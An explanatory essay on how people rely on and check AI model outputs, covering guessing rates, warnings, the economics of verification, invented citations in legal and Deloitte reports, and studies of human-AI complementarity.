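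Leading models of late 2026 differ greatly in how often they guess at questions they cannot answer correctly. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon's 11% was at its high setting, and Artificial Analysis' results page lists it at 4% on medium, so the amount of computation a user allows may also matter.

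A model with excellent knowledge can still have a high guessing rate. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. About 12% of its responses were therefore wrong, and the other 9% were partial answers or refusals. This gives a guessing rate of about 57% (12 of 21).

Compare it with an imaginary cautious model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and guesses on only 4% of the rest:

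| For every 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Share of right and wrong answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 13% |
| Imaginary cautious model | 60 | 1.6 | 38.4 | 2.6% |

Fable gives 19 more right answers than the cautious model and about 10 more wrong ones. If nobody checks the answers, the cautious model is the better choice whenever one wrong answer does more harm than about two right answers do good. A wrong answer that causes a missed deadline easily does that much harm, but a weak suggestion in a brainstorming session does not. A lawyer who checks every answer anyway would probably prefer Fable.

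A low guessing rate is not enough to recommend a model either. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the results page, at 8%.

Models have improved a great deal on this test. When Artificial Analysis launched it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Fable now gives more than six right answers for every wrong one, on a revised version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. But the test covers facts models learned in training, so it cannot measure how often a model with access to a legal database would make mistakes.

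### Advisers that withhold advice

When a model declines a question, it may also change how people treat the advice it gives on others. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. They chose an option, saw the system's advice and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. The other group was told that the system would give advice only when it judged this beneficial, and saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four tasks. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the recommended option on the last two tasks, where everyone received advice.

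Among the 30% or so who rated their financial skills highest, withholding some advice raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, although that drop was not statistically significant. Withholding some advice seems to have spared the self-rated experts some of the effort of weighing it.

The experiment doesn't show that declining helps people detect errors, because all the advice was sound. The researchers chose at random which tasks would come without advice, yet the self-rated experts still became more receptive to it. A system that declined for no good reason might therefore gain the same trust, though that trust would be at least partly justified if the system withheld its least reliable answers.

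The comparison group may also have made the effect look larger. On the two tasks where the other group saw no advice, the comparison group received a recommendation. It often added nothing, because it favoured one good option even if the person had already chosen another. People who think they know the subject may have found that irritating.

### General warnings

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is the same whether an answer is right or wrong, so it cannot show which answers to doubt. It could still prompt people to look for other evidence.

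In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) report a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. Students chose between two diagnoses for each of three written cases, then read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis. Half of the students saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

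The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The students already gave the advice little weight, and a warning could not reduce it much further. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of switching with a warning ran from less than half to more than double the odds without one, so the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The researchers also wrote the cases to fit both diagnoses, so the trial could not test whether a warning helps people reject wrong advice in particular. Students who kept their diagnosis explained their disagreement more often with the warning (60%, compared with 51% without it), but this difference could be due to chance.

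Other studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review had similar results. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people logic problems and estimation tasks with a model's advice. They tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on the words the model was least certain of, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly relying on the model or wrongly rejecting its advice. Spearing and colleagues (2025) found that discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

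More specific warnings look more promising. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people descriptions of when a system tended to fail, which improved their detection of errors and their reliance on the system across three kinds of task. For the junior lawyer, the equivalent would be a note that the model often miscalculates deadlines when a debtor has acknowledged the debt. She would then know to look for a letter like the supplier's before trusting the March date. Someone has to test the model on such cases before writing the note, and repeat the tests when the developer replaces the model.

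## What makes people check, and when does checking pay?

If the junior lawyer knows that the model often miscalculates deadlines after a debtor has acknowledged a debt, she knows where to look. She still has to decide whether checking is worth her time, then find and fix any mistake. If she produces a dozen documents a week with a model's help, she can't examine every sentence as closely as the March deadline.

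### From doubt to correction

Checking has three steps: noticing that a claim might be wrong, finding evidence that does not come from the model, and correcting the work. People can doubt an answer and never look it up, or look it up and miss the error. Blanchard and colleagues similarly separate scepticism, verification and reliance. Most of the studies they reviewed measured only reliance, so when a remedy fails we often can't tell which step went wrong.

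The chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose the lawyer doubts three quarters of the wrong deadlines she sees, finds the right evidence for four fifths of those, and always corrects the memo when she does. She catches 60% of the wrong deadlines. If fluent prose cuts the share she doubts to one quarter, she catches only 20%, even though she is just as good at finding evidence. She can rely less on doubt by checking certain claims in every memo, as pilots go through a checklist even when nothing seems wrong.

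### Cheap and expensive checks

Some claims take seconds to check, and others take about as long as doing the work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches common legal errors with the checks that catch them. The table adds an arithmetic error and rough estimates of the effort each check takes.

| Fault in the memo | What exposes it | Effort |
|---|---|---|
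| A cited case does not exist | Looking up the citation | Seconds |
| A total is wrong | Adding the figures again | Seconds or minutes |
| A higher court has overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a decision | Minutes, usually with a paid subscription |
| The case does not support the point | Reading the case | Minutes to hours |
| The memo leaves out a strong argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Often close to writing the memo |

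Checking for omissions takes a lot of work in most fields, because the reader has to go back to the original material. A programmer can run tests on a function in seconds, but may have to read all the code to find a security flaw that the tests don't cover.

Errors that take more work to find matter more as models improve. Hicks describes recent research by the legal AI company Harvey, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A brief with these faults could still pass the easiest check, which is whether the cases it cites exist.

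People seem more likely to check advice when checking takes less effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with advice from a simulated AI. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the maze.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth making when

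error rate × chance of catching the error × loss > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes 12 minutes of a lawyer's time, which costs $40 at $200 an hour. It catches 60% of errors, and each error that gets through costs $5,000.

| Share of memos with an error | Expected benefit of a check | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $150 | +$110 |
| 2% | $60 | +$20 |
| 1.33% | $40 | $0 |
| 0.5% | $15 | −$25 |

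At an error rate of 0.5%, a firm that checked 200 memos would spend $8,000 to save an average of $3,000. It would do better to check only the memos most likely to be wrong. Suppose 1,000 memos contain five errors, four of them in the 100 memos where a debtor had acknowledged the debt. Checking all 1,000 would cost $40,000 and save $15,000, while checking only those 100 would cost $4,000 and save $12,000.

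Very cheap checks are worth doing even when errors are extremely rare. If looking up a citation costs 50 cents of the lawyer's time and nearly always exposes a fake, the check is worthwhile as long as more than one citation in 10,000 is fake.

The rule requires an error rate for the specific tool and task, and published figures are a poor substitute. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time even though they retrieved documents before answering. The tools dated from 2024, and many false statements in a research answer would never cost anyone $5,000. A firm that used 17% in the formula would greatly overestimate the value of checking.

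### What the rule leaves out

The formula assumes that each check catches errors independently. Two independent checks that each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84%. But if the lawyer asks a second model trained on much the same text, it may miss the same errors as the first, and the total could stay near 60%. The same error can also recur across clients. A model that applies one limitation rule incorrectly may give the same wrong deadline in 50 memos, so finding the mistake once could save 50 claims, far more than the formula assumes.

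Rare, very large losses can raise the average loss from an error far above the typical one. If one error in 1,000 costs the firm $10 million instead of $5,000, the average loss rises to about $15,000. At an error rate of 0.5%, this raises the expected benefit of a check from $15 to $45, which makes the check worthwhile. A firm would have to see thousands of errors to estimate that one-in-1,000 chance well. The average also doesn't account for the fact that a $10 million loss might close the firm.

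The person who decides whether to check often bears only part of the loss. If the firm would pay $1,000 of the $5,000 loss and its client the rest, a check at a 2% error rate is worth $12 to the firm and $60 to the two together, so the firm saves money by not checking. Courts sometimes shift losses back to the person responsible for checking. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations.

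Checking can also introduce errors. Some of the dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study changed right answers to wrong ones, and a lawyer reviewing a correct memo can do the same. A full calculation of the benefit of checking would subtract that harm and the time spent making corrections.

### Why rare errors are harder to spot

The chance of catching an error tends to fall as errors become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

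Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted mammograms into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the inserted cases. When radiologists read the same cases in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

People who rarely find problems stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report one. Most of the effect seems to be a change in response bias, not sensitivity. Some of that change is reasonable. Suppose an odd phrase appears in 50% of wrong memos and 5% of right ones. If 10% of memos are wrong, a memo with the phrase has a 53% chance of being wrong. If 0.5% are wrong, the chance is only about 5%, so the lawyer will find nothing in 19 of every 20 memos she checks because of the phrase, and she may well learn to ignore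 it. Yet with the catch rate and loss used above, checking a memo with that phrase is still worth about $143, more than three times what the check costs.

People miss more when they monitor for long stretches. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% in the first half hour and just over a quarter in the second. This decline is most relevant to people who review a model's output all day, such as staff who approve drafts in a queue.

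Searching an image for a few seconds is quite different from reading a legal memo, so these percentages do not carry over to knowledge work. But people reading memos probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In many experiments on generative models, about half of the answers contained planted errors, far more than people meet in normal work. This gave participants more chances to discover that the adviser was unreliable, so the experiments may overstate the share of errors people catch when a model is nearly always right.

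One way to reduce missed errors is to make errors less rare in the work people check. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of searching in which targets were frequent and they received full feedback. A law firm could plant known errors in some of the memos its staff review, tell them afterwards what they missed, and remove the errors before the memos are sent out. This would also let the firm estimate the share of errors its staff catch, though they would probably raise more false alarms.

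### Making people think first

Designers have also tried to prompt doubt with cognitive forcing functions, which are features that interrupt a quick judgement so that the person has to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

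In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs meant to make people think about an AI's advice before accepting it. The study predates the wide use of chatbots. Its 199 participants chose ingredient substitutions to reduce the carbohydrates in meals, most with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One design made people choose before seeing the advice, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. People rated the most effective designs worst, and those who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others.

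Later results are less encouraging. In a very small study, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) asked 11 people to write customer-support conversations with a language model that sometimes invented content. Forcing functions, which made people read the source first, highlight the relevant passage or formulate their own reply before using the model's, did not consistently protect the quality of the work. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites findings that forcing can even increase automation bias in some settings.

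A likely reason is that forcing people to think gives them nothing to check the answer with. It prompts them to look for a mistake, which helps if they already know enough to find it. A moment's thought may be enough for someone choosing ingredients, but someone predicting violence may be no surer after an hour. *AI Watchdog* reports a consistent result: people who saw part of an AI's solution accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but seeing the complete solution worked better still.

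Answering before seeing the advice takes a lot of effort in knowledge work. The dermatology physicians could commit to an answer in one line, but a lawyer would have to write the memo she wanted the model to write. She could instead write down only the deadline she expects and the two or three facts it depends on. Even this may not always be necessary, since the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial also benefited when they consulted the AI first.

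Friction has to be selective to be affordable. A 30-second delay on each of 40 requests a day would take 20 minutes, worth about $67 at the lawyer's rate. Delaying only the four requests that involve a deadline or a large sum would take two minutes. Constant interruptions also become less effective. *Who Does What?* mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance and trust.

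User satisfaction is a poor guide to how much friction to add. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people chose cars using either a language-model search tool or a traditional search engine. They were more satisfied with the language-model tool even when their decisions were less accurate.

### Incentives and training

Paying people for right answers makes them check more. In the maze studies, a larger bonus reduced overreliance. Higher stakes had a similar effect in Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, as did rewards combined with feedback in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. But people do more of whatever is rewarded, which may not be accuracy. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment in which rewarding originality led writers to copy fewer AI suggestions word for word. That makes texts more varied but doesn't make their facts more reliable.

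Ordinary workplaces often reward finishing quickly over checking. A partner can see that a junior lawyer finished a memo by noon, but can't see the error she would have caught by spending another hour on it. Planted errors would also help here, because a manager could see who caught them and reward those people.

Training has a mixed record. Teaching Skitka's students about automation bias reduced only their errors of commission, and a 20-hour course did not stop the physicians in Pakistan from accepting planted errors. General training can even backfire. In a 2023 experiment with Boston Consulting Group consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues included a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 70% of the consultants given only GPT-4 solved it, compared with about 60% of those who also had brief training in prompting it. Learning to prompt GPT-4 may have made them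 more confident in it. Training that describes where a particular model fails looks more useful, as Cabrera and colleagues' results suggested.

### Invented cases in court filings

Looking up a citation takes seconds, yet lawyers keep filing briefs that cite decisions a model invented. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York personal injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such cases, the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them little access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist.

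The airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find the cases. Steven Schwartz, who had done the research, had also failed to find some of them. Both facts gave him reason to doubt the cases, but he did not correct the brief. According to the law firm Proskauer, he explained at the hearing that he had thought ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". Judge Kevin Castel concluded that Schwartz had "consciously avoided confirming" that two of the cases were fake. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca, the attorney of record, did not check the cases at all. Legal Dive reports that the judge faulted him for not reading any of them.

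When the court questioned the decisions they had cited, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies. ChatGPT had written those too, so the supposed evidence came from the same source as the error. Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He pointed out in the *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* that fake opinions also waste the court's time, and the time and money the other side spends exposing them.

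The problem continued despite the publicity. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put Charlotin's count at about 712 decisions worldwide, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that tracks the database. Hicks wrote in November that most cases involved people representing themselves, but more than 800 involved licensed lawyers.

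These figures are not enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with a model's help. The database mainly covers cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out the fakes that lawyers caught before filing and those that nobody has noticed. Some of the growth must come from wider use of models, and some from judges and opponents who now look for fakes.

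The later cases are harder to excuse, since lawyers have had years of warning. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 after finding that she had used AI to draft most or all of a reply brief, had not verified the result, and was not forthcoming when the court asked about it. Software could do the easiest part of the checking. Free Law Project, the non-profit for which Hicks writes, offers developers a tool that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. A lawyer who ran it on every brief would not need to suspect a problem before checking, though she would still have to read the real cases.

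### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The consulting firm Deloitte had a review process, and its client also looked over the references, but invented sources were still published. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations gave the firm a contract worth about A$440,000 to review the computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations.

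Deloitte explained what went wrong in a letter of 2 September 2025 that the Department of Finance later released. At the end of the project, staff used generative AI to shorten the summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. One of the tools ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, models from 2023 and 2024. Their training had stressed reviewing all output against source materials. The staff reviewed this output and corrected some errors but missed others. Deloitte called these "publishing related tasks", which may explain why nobody examined the results as closely as they would have examined findings.

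The client made a similar mistake. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that an official sent Deloitte a list of "initial formatting issues" three days before the date of the final report. Nine of the 12 items were broken links and three concerned page numbers. This check could not have exposed the sources that later caused trouble, because they were books and journal articles cited without links. Exposing them required searching for the titles, which apparently nobody did.

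An academic who knew the field finally noticed errors in the report's references and contacted a journalist, who wrote to the department on 22 August. Two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford did not exist, and neither, apparently, did an article attributed to Carolyn Adams. The report also gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney.

Deloitte then handled the correction badly. It replied the same day that the errors were confined to footnotes and the reference list, and it proposed new references. In six places it replaced one of the non-existent books with the same chapter from a real book. Finding a new source for a sentence is a weak correction unless someone also checks whether the sentence is still justified. Five days later, the journalist pointed out that the report's main text quoted a judge's words from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that contained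 neither the words nor those paragraphs.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations checked each reference, and Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a wider review. In September, the department asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back and complained that Deloitte had not told it that AI had caused the errors. CFO Dive reports that the firm refunded over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's original value. In its apology of 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", but it maintained throughout that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. The corrected report needed more work, and another version replaced it in February 2026, according to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page.

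A year after the refund, Deloitte faced a similar demand from Western Australia, which had paid A$166,000 for a study of university mergers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* that critics, starting with a post on Reddit, had found AI-generated references to sources that did not exist. Guardian Australia then found wrong totals in the appendix, including A$399 million for two costs that add up to A$659 million. It is unclear whether AI caused that mistake, but a reviewer could have found it in seconds by adding the two figures.

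## When does a person with a model beat either alone?

Checking a model's work catches some mistakes, but it takes time and can introduce new ones. A firm might therefore do better to leave some work entirely to the model or entirely to a lawyer. Combining the two works best only where there is complementarity, meaning that a person and a model perform better together than either does alone.

A model can help someone a great deal even if the two together don't outperform the better of them alone. In the earlier 100-case example, following the adviser in 75% of disagreements raised the user's score from 60 to 75, but the adviser alone would have scored 80.

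### Different mistakes, and a way to tell who is right

A lawyer and a model that both work out deadlines can together do better than either alone only if they make mistakes on different deadlines. If the lawyer is wrong wherever the model is wrong, she cannot correct it. When they disagree, someone must also be able to tell which is right often enough for good corrections to outnumber bad ones.

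This becomes much harder as models improve. The table is again based on a lawyer who is right in 60 of 100 cases and whose errors are independent of the model's. The last column shows the most right advice she could reject and still match the model, if she also rejected all the wrong advice.

| Model right (of 100) | Only the lawyer right | Only the model right | Best possible joint score | Right advice she can afford to reject |
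|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12 | 32 | 92 | 37.5% |
| 95 | 3 | 38 | 98 | 7.9% |
| 99 | 0.6 | 39.6 | 99.6 | 1.5% |

A person and a model can also divide the work. For example, a lawyer can interview the client and the model can search for court decisions. This avoids having to choose between two complete answers, but someone still has to know whether the person or the model does each part better.

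### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons. To put different tasks on one scale, the paper uses Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

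| People with AI, compared with | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people beat AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
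| The better of the two, where AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better on average than the better of the two. Only 34 comparisons involved creation, so the true effect could be zero, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant.

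How well the combination did depended most on whether people or the AI were better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

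The hotel reviews offered about as much room for improvement as the birds. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, either the person or the AI, or both, would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. That left room to improve on the better of the two by 15 points on reviews and 14 on birds. People working with the AI gained nine points on the birds and lost four on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject better than the AI are also better at deciding when to trust it. This seems likely, because someone who can't recognise a fake review has little basis for judging the AI's opinion of it.

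Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, so the gain of 0.64 is probably too high. They found no such signs for the loss of 0.23. That loss is measured against the better of the two, which is a demanding standard because a firm often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or the model will do better on a new task. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to establish that dividing the work is better.

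Most of the systems in this meta-analysis were not generative, and its search ended only seven months after ChatGPT's release, so its exact averages are a poor guide to current models. A newer review by Riva and colleagues (October 2026) still relies on the meta-analysis for its conclusion about complementarity and does not pool later experiments. The effect of relative skill is more likely to last than the averages are. It suggests that people will add less by choosing between answers as models outperform them on more tasks.

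### The consultants and GPT-4

The best-known experiment on generative AI in knowledge work took place at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. The journal version of the study, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026), reports results for 758 consultants, about 7% of the firm's staff at that level. Each consultant first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do a similar task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts. Good performance could improve their standing at the firm and their bonuses.

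About half of the consultants (385) developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing customers into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had tested these tasks to confirm that GPT-4 did them well from simple prompts.

The other 373 consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers adjusted the task until GPT-4 got it wrong when someone just pasted in the instructions and the data.

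| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand problem: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand problem: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand problem: coherence of the answer (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

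GPT-4 made the consultants faster and better at developing the shoe. Those who had done worst on the first task gained most, but the stronger half also improved. When product design students with footwear experience regraded all 18 tasks, they found even larger gains.

On the brand problem, consultants with GPT-4 were right less often than those without it, but they wrote more persuasive answers. Graders who judged coherence without knowing the correct recommendation preferred answers written with GPT-4, even among wrong answers. A partner who judged the work by how well it read would therefore have favoured the groups that made more mistakes.

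The experiment did not include a group of answers from GPT-4 alone, so it cannot show whether consultants with GPT-4 did better than GPT-4 alone on the shoe tasks. On the brand problem, most consultants with GPT-4 avoided the mistake it made when used alone, but they did worse than colleagues without it. This drop in accuracy shows that experienced professionals can adopt a model's mistake on familiar work. It does not show how often they meet such problems, since the researchers chose this one because GPT-4 failed on it.

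Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between what AI does well and badly a "jagged frontier", because two tasks that seem equally hard to a consultant can lie on opposite sides of it. They also stress that new models move it. In late 2025, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a somewhat similar problem (*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 2026). Participants received an email from an imaginary boss and had to work out from several sources what had gone wrong in a business, then reply with a solution. Access to GPT-4.1 raised scores by 0.83 standard deviations among people with more education and by 1.24 among those with less. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because the Argentine problem was not designed to defeat the model.

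Models have improved a lot since then. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, November 2026) tested 11 leading models on everyday office work and found that they met 92.8% of the requirements whose difficulty was purely technical. A current model would probably notice the details in the interview notes, so the 84%, 71% and 60% are best read as results from an earlier generation of models. A study of consultants today would need a harder problem to show the same effect.

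The Argentine results also suggest that a good model leaves less for the person to contribute. The more educated group outscored the less educated one by 0.55 standard deviations without AI, but by only 0.14 with it. Cruces and colleagues explain that the model took over work such as formulating and writing the answer, which the less educated participants found harder. The remaining gap may be because the more educated group wrote better prompts and made better additions to the model's text.

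### Doctors, models and both

Some of the clearest cases of human judgement making a model's answers worse come from diagnosis. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored about 90%, so physicians with access to it would have scored about 14 points higher if they had submitted its answers unchanged.

The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues supports the same conclusion with a newer system. After seeing the system's answers, the physicians were right 82.6% of the time. If all 110 of their successful corrections came from following right advice, the published rates imply that the system alone was right about 87% of the time. By the same calculation, the physicians rejected about 31 wrong answers from the system, but also about 61 right ones that would have corrected their own mistakes. They did not distinguish good advice from bad well enough to outperform the system alone.

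These comparisons make the model look more independent than it is. In Goh and colleagues' trial, the model received a finished written case. Someone had already questioned and examined the patient, ordered tests and decided which findings to record, and the researchers had written the prompt. A hospital that removed its doctors would not get the model's 90%, because nobody would produce the case summaries. The trial does suggest that doctors should be slower to overrule a strong model on a question that can be answered from a written summary.

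The results are also averages over cases of unequal importance. A doctor who rejects several of the model's correct answers about mild rashes but catches one melanoma it missed lowers the average score and may still do more good than harm. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that keeping a person involved can be worthwhile if that person prevents rare errors with very serious consequences. But doctors would have to be better at spotting those errors than at spotting others, and neither average score can show whether they are.

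### Professionals working with agents

Newer studies give people an agent that can do the whole task, which changes the person's role. For *CollabSkill*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 93 American workers with an average of 9.6 years' experience in their occupations through the freelancing site Upwork. The workers completed 386 sessions on realistic tasks from their own fields, which included law, finance and medicine. The researchers paired them at random with one of five agents from early 2026, including Codex running GPT-5.2 and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two of the agents, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, also scored each finished product from 0 to 100.

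The researchers also had agents do the tasks alone. Workers in the top quarter for skill at collaboration did better with an agent than the agent did alone in 74% of comparisons, while those in the bottom quarter did so in only 27%.

The method itself produces part of the contrast between the two groups. Shao and colleagues estimated each worker's skill from the same session scores that they then compared with the agent's. A worker who happened to do well in four sessions would be placed in the top quarter and also win most comparisons. Riva and colleagues therefore treat the contrast as descriptive. A fairer test would rank workers on some sessions and compare them with the agent on others.

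When the agent worked alone, it also had the advantage of instructions written by AI researchers. Some workers may have done worse than the agent alone because they gave it worse instructions, not because they spoiled a good draft. Workers who showed more signs of skilful use, such as clarifying the goal, tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.26), but the number of messages they sent made no clear difference.

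Among the three command-line agents, Gemini CLI had the highest average score working alone (79.4) and Claude Code the lowest (77.2), but Claude Code ranked first and Gemini CLI last when they worked with people. Claude Cowork, which uses the same model as Claude Code but has a graphical interface, ranked higher still. The solo scores were close, and the ranking could change with newer versions, but a firm that wants its staff to work with an agent should still test how well they perform together.

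In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched more closely what people do while an agent works. They gave 20 designers, product managers, programmers and data scientists at a large technology company 30 minutes with a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task, taken from a real hiring test, was to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company, but the data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated.

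Working alone, the agent made up a substitute for the missing record, then predicted that substitute from the same information it had used to create it. For example, it might label people who attended few meetings as likely to leave, then find that people who attend few meetings are likely to leave. The resulting accuracy of about 90% or more is not evidence that the agent can predict the real outcome. Data scientists call this mistake label leakage.

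Only two participants, both data scientists, recognised or deliberately avoided the leakage. Fifteen participants finished with a working model, and 11 of those models contained the leakage. None of those 11 people noticed it, although four had relevant expertise. The task seems ideal for complementarity, because a person who understood leakage could correct the agent's main mistake and leave it to write the code.

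Experts broke the task into steps and questioned the agent's choices more often than novices did. On average, they answered 51% of questions about their own work correctly, compared with 22% for novices. Their work was slightly more valid (59% compared with 50%), but they completed less of the task. Participants who understood their work well completed 30% of the task, compared with 76% for those who understood it poorly. Two designers completed the whole task but could not answer any of the questions about their work.

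Participants who trusted AI more felt more confident in the result and more satisfied, but their work was no better. Ma and colleagues present these findings as ideas for larger studies to test, because the sample was small and came from one company. The short time limit probably exaggerated the conflict between understanding and finishing, and an expert with a day to work might have managed both.

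Together, the two studies suggest that expertise makes complementarity possible but does not guarantee it. Experts have to use what they know where the agent goes wrong, but three of the eight experts in Ma and colleagues' study understood nothing about what they had produced. One had handed the work to several agents and ran out of time to review it.

### What people add to a better model

Even when a model answers a question better on average than a person, the person can improve the result by changing the question. A junior lawyer may know that her client wants to keep buying from a supplier that owes it money, and would rather settle than sue. She may also have a letter in which the supplier admitted the debt. The model cannot take either into account until someone provides that information.

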